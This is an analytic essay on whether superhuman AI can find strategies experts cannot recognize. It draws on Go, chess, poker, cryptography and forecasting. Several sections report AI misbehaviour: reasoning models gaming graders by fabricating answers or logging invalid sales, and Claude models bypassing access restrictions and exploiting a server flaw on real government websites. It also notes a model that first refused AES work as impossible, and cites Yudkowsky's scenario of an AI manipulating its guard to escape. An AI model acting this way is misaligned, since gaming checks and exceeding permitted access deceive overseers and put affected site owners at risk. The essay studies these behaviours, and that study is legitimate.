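We can't tell from professionals' improvement over several years whether they understood any particular idea. A chess experiment tested understanding more directly. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for concepts, which they represented as directions in its internal activations associated with particular plans. They kept concepts that contained information absent from human games and that they could teach to another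 AI system. For each concept, they then picked positions in which AlphaZero's move depended on it.

Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They first chose moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions, and finally chose moves in new positions that used the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

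| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they improved from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn would chase it away, because the pawn's advance would weaken the black king's position many moves later. The grandmaster had developed the bishop to a natural square. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever and explained what it achieved.

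Another case comes close to a true failure of recognition. AlphaZero, a pawn behind, advanced a pawn on the side of the board to gain space. The grandmaster, who had already studied the concept, considered this move in the final test but rejected it because one reply seemed to keep Black's extra material. AlphaZero calculated past that reply and evaluated the black rook as badly placed.

The experiment was small and had no comparison group, and the final positions may have been easier than the first ones. More seriously for this dispute, Schut and colleagues discarded concepts that they could not teach to another AI system. Their result shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts that are new to them, but it can't show how many of the rest they could not learn.

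Something similar happened in poker. Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet many times the size of the pot, which good players had long associated with bad play. Noam Brown, who led the project, recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that at the end of each day the professionals received a log of every hand the program had held, and they still lost. Very large bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

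### How people beat superhuman programs

By 2022 KataGo was far stronger than any person, and professionals used it for training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat it. These adversaries had access to the KataGo network's evaluation of any position but not to its weights, and in play they could only place stones or pass.

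The first adversary found a loophole in the scoring. It left a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory and tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early. Human players would normally agree to remove those stones before scoring, but under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, they stopped the territory from counting. Krakovna and colleagues describe a spectrum of solutions from the flipped Lego block to Move 37, and they grant that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. The passing trick falls somewhere in between, since it wins legally but few players would call it good Go.

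After the team blocked this trick, a second adversary found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture. The adversary, which lost to human amateurs, won 97 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, and 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million.

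Anyone who judged the second adversary by its general standard of play would have expected it to lose, so its strategy probably counts as unrecognized, although nobody collected forecasts. Observers lacked a fact about the opponent, as in the tic-tac-toe tournament where a far-away move crashed the other programs. But a Go expert on the team studied the game records and understood the attack well enough to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone.

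The weakness has been hard to remove. After KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, the original adversary almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the updated program at 4,096 simulations. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new versions of the attack won 65 percent of games against KataGo's December 2023 version and 56 percent against its May 2024 version, even though the May version ran 65,536 simulations per move. These attacks took a great deal of computing and thousands of practice games against a fixed opponent, so they do not show that people could improvise a win against a stronger system they meet only once.

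### Which grades of surprise Go supports

Go gives firm evidence of unforeseen strategies. Move 37 broke a convention that professionals had learned as children, and apparently nobody used the ring attack for years, even though many strong players were training with KataGo.

There is also some evidence of unrecognized strategies. Players mistook Move 37 for an error, and a chess grandmaster considered AlphaZero's pawn advance and rejected it. But these experts already knew the rules and had only failed to see their consequences. In several cases, they corrected their mistake after a few seconds of thought or a look at the program's calculations. These failures support Yudkowsky's claim on the small scale he gave it.

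The evidence for unexplained strategies is weak. Silver says that Move 37 is now part of Go knowledge. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone can usefully explain the move in words, because it rests on a feeling for which positions turn out well over the next 50 to 100 moves. But professionals can train that feeling by practicing with programs. The strongest sign of a lasting gap is the rising error rate that Cerioli and colleagues found in complex positions, which may mean that people know what good play involves but cannot calculate it reliably during a game.

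Go also shows when people can predict a winner without predicting the moves. Few people predicted the winner of the 2016 match. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, recalls expecting an easy victory, and Google wrote that the result surprised everyone, including its own team. An improved AlphaGo then won 60 online games in a row against professionals, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. By then people could predict the winner of its next game against a professional, though not the moves. That prediction relied on a record of games against opponents who were trying to play well. KataGo had a similar record, but that record did not predict its results against an adversary trained only to find its weaknesses.

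## Language-model agents and the objection that games and simulators are too simple

A program like AlphaGo trains under fixed rules and can play as many practice games as its makers can afford. According to the narrow-domain objection, surprises in such settings are weak evidence about strategy in the open world, where nobody knows all the rules, much of the relevant information is hidden, and a failed attempt can do serious harm or rule out another try. For years people could argue about this only in principle, but there is now some direct evidence because developers have built agents on language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text) and let them run code, use websites and work on research problems.

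### Why games are unusual

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called games "a very, very unusual thing" in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, and the objective can be written in one line. AlphaZero got 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, whereas the designer of a self-driving car has to weigh arriving promptly against obeying traffic law and protecting human life. Games also suit self-play, in which a program plays copies of itself and so always has an opponent of its own strength. But self-play requires a realistic simulator. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, pointed out that the successes had all come where people could simulate the world perfectly. Simulators of the time did not model touch well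 enough to teach a robot to screw on a bottle cap.

These differences don't all matter equally. Libratus beat professionals at poker despite hidden information, and some real problems are structured much like games. In protein folding, chemists roughly know the rules but cannot search through all the possible shapes. The objection is therefore strongest for problems that lack a clear score and easy practice.

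Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), apply the objection to strategy. They expect AI to surpass people at hacking, software engineering and parts of science, and they assume for the sake of argument that someone will build a system that plans over years. But they doubt that such a system would gain much from "three-dimensional chess", meaning long, branching plans that people cannot follow.

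Their main reason is that the world is hard to predict. Forecasting errors grow with the time horizon until even a sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb, as happens with the weather. Extra skill can make little difference under these conditions. Suppose, for example, that a small error in a forecast doubles every two days. An agent that measures the present 1,000 times more accurately than its rivals can forecast only about 20 days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000.

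Long-term strategy is also hard to learn. If each step can lead to a dead end and the reward comes only at the finish, the share of attempts that teach the system anything shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5 percent risk per step, again an invented figure, 36 percent of attempts get through 20 steps but only about 1 in 28,500 gets through 200. Chess programs can cope because they choose among few legal moves and can return to the same position to try something else, which nobody can do in a negotiation or a war.

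Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests as evidence from people. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leading a company, we would expect executives to come from the top 0.1 percent. The comparison covers only the human range, so it is weak evidence about a system far outside that range.

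The argument from prediction is also incomplete, because an agent that can correct course along the way does not have to forecast its whole route. Unpredictability makes long chains of exact moves fail, but an agent that notices more and reacts faster at each step could still win. A reader commented under the essay that an AI needs to find only one elaborate plan that works, so a general tendency toward diminishing returns does not rule out the danger.

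### What each side has to assume

Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the simplicity of games. He expects that if a superhuman player can baffle experts even in Go, a superhuman reasoner will baffle them more in a domain whose rules they do not fully know. His example of such a domain is the brain of a person guarding a confined AI, where he expects a superhuman agent's moves to look like magic.

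Barak and Edelman are sceptical that greater intelligence helps much with persuasion. They note that being much more intelligent than a dog does little to help a person talk it out of a bone. But a person can offer the dog a piece of meat, and that works because the person knows something about dogs.

Much of the disagreement depends on how far performance in a domain can rise above the human level, which Katja Grace (2022) calls headroom in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She sees little headroom where people are already close to the best possible result, as in tic-tac-toe or the design of forks, or where chaos makes forecasting impossible for anyone. She sees more where people use inefficient methods, as they did for arithmetic before calculators, and in contests, where being slightly better than the opponent can be enough. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in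 the domains that matter, but says this isn't obvious. War and politics are hard to classify because they are contests but also chaotic.

Yudkowsky's reply therefore depends on why people understand a domain poorly. The 11th-century householder didn't know the gas laws that people later discovered, but even much cleverer meteorologists could not forecast the weather a year ahead. If our ignorance of minds and societies is mostly like the medieval ignorance of gases, a smarter agent could find and use what we have missed, provided it can learn without millions of practice games. The objection holds only if our ignorance is mostly like our inability to forecast distant weather, or if gathering the missing facts would take so long that people would notice.

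Barak and Edelman add that people facing such an agent would have AI tools of their own. They also think that even a complex system could explain its reasoning to a simple verifier, just as undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics although it took many scientists to discover it. They describe a possible exception in chess, where a program may sacrifice its queen because it has a good answer to every reply, and to every reply after that, so the only full explanation is an enormous tree of variations. They doubt that strategies like this would work in a chaotic world, or that a company's board would trust an AI that proposed one.

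### Tests with planted loopholes

Controlled tests show that language models game specifications too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a model can score well by doing something its users do not want. In one, the model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The model has information that the grader will check only whether every task has an answer in the right format. It counts as gaming if the model makes up an answer without mentioning that the file is empty. In another setting, a sales agent can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale.

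Every frontier model in the study gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. The developers of these three models have since released newer ones.

The researchers also compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model was the first with more training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed the settings more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. An increase of 170 percent would take a rate of 10 percent to 27 percent. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from examples of written reasoning. On average, rates rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, perhaps because much of the training used coding tasks. Some of the increase may reflect greater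 skill, since the first models sometimes could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

The researchers planted these loopholes and chose ones that are easy to exploit. Their study therefore measures how readily models exploit a flaw, and it could not have revealed a strategy the researchers had not thought of. They acknowledge that it may miss more complex exploits.

One of their results does bear on foresight. When they told models not to use the specific exploit in each setting, the rate fell for every model except one whose rate was already low. In the sales setting it fell almost to zero. But they could write those instructions only because they knew the exploits, and they expect such warnings to work less well in real use, where nobody knows all the exploits.

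Artificial conditions are a common weakness in this research. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three team members independently rated whether each study measured the right thing, covered it fully and would generalize to real conditions. No study got the top rating for generalizing to real conditions (external validity). The team judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

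The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, and only two of its studies concern specification gaming, which it calls reward hacking. Its eight properties do not include the ability to devise strategies that people cannot recognize. The low ratings are not evidence of safety because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, researchers may have no responsible way to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions.

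### Unintended actions on real websites

Some less artificial evidence comes from accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude models did on real websites, some belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

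Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), one model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, and the company has since restricted some types of internet access during testing.

These cases rebut one version of the objection, that exploits are peculiar to simulators. Nobody built the websites to test for gaming, yet Claude found flaws and workarounds in them. Krakovna and colleagues had predicted this, arguing that designers of real systems also make false assumptions. But the tricks are ordinary enough that a web developer could understand any of them from a one-line description, and the police tip looks more like a mistake than a strategy.

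### The attack on HAWK

A result in cryptography is better evidence that AI can find strategies experts have missed in a demanding field. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

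For a small version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended. The designers withdrew it from consideration, according to Greg Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026).

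The attack uses a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient way to find such a symmetry would give an attack, but they had not established whether one could be found in HAWK. So experts had foreseen the general method but not that it would work on HAWK. An expert who saw the symmetry would probably have recognized immediately that it allowed an attack. AI systems can also miss a promising idea. Two Claude agents investigated this one, and the first rejected it as infeasible before the second made it work.

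Mythos Preview's second result was harder to check than the HAWK attack, which people could run. It concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, which scrambles data in ten rounds. Researchers often study weakened versions, and the model sped up the best existing attack of its type on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The improved attack still needs 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages, so nobody can carry it out, and people had to check the mathematics. The model developed the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. The Hacker News (2026) described verification as the visible bottleneck in the work.

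This is some evidence against Christiano's view that checking is much easier than finding in virtually every field of research. The researchers were not cryptographers, though, and specialists might have been quicker. They also succeeded, so the attack has been explained. The case suggests that people may depend on slow expert work to check proposals they cannot simply test.

The narrow-domain objection still partly applies to cryptography. A signature scheme has exact, published rules, and a computer can test many ideas about it with little computation. As in Go, the experts had missed a consequence of rules they knew. But real systems depend on cryptography, so an agent that excelled at it could do damage elsewhere without understanding politics or psychology. Barak and Edelman can accept this, since they expected AI to excel at hacking and other tasks with results that people can evaluate.

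The model also did not choose its own targets. It first declined to work on AES on the grounds that an improvement was impossible, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to look for something new.

### Forecasting and open-ended research

Forecasting contests test judgment about the open world more directly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a report for the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked individually above every bot.

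Other comparisons support the same conclusion but are open to dispute. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares current models with forecasts that people made in 2024, using a statistical adjustment to make the two comparable. *Not So Fast*, by the forecasting company Good Judgment, objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. The summer Metaculus Cup avoids that problem because it is a live contest open to people and bots. A bot was leading it on August 20, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by Robert de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company.

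A tie with the best human forecasters is compatible with both sides of the dispute. Barak and Edelman would expect bots to level off near the point where events become unpredictable for everyone. But a system on its way past the human level would also tie with people for a while, and the bots had closed nearly all of a large gap within a year. Over the next few seasons, a lasting plateau would be evidence for a ceiling, and a growing lead would be evidence against one. But the contests measure only prediction, which doesn't require making anything happen or dealing with an opponent who reacts.

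Agents also have trouble when they have no score to improve. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about a 2026 study, lists a lack of creativity and judgment among their current limitations. Agents may also be poor at learning from a few attempts. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced a test based on a complex board game, and the first results suggested that AI struggles to improve through experience. Developers have released stronger models since, but the result fits the view that AlphaGo owed much of its strength to practice on a scale the open world rarely allows.

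Better training may remove these weaknesses. According to the post on open-ended research, progress could still slow down if agents have to collect data from real-world experiments. An agent looking for facts that people don't know might face the same delay.
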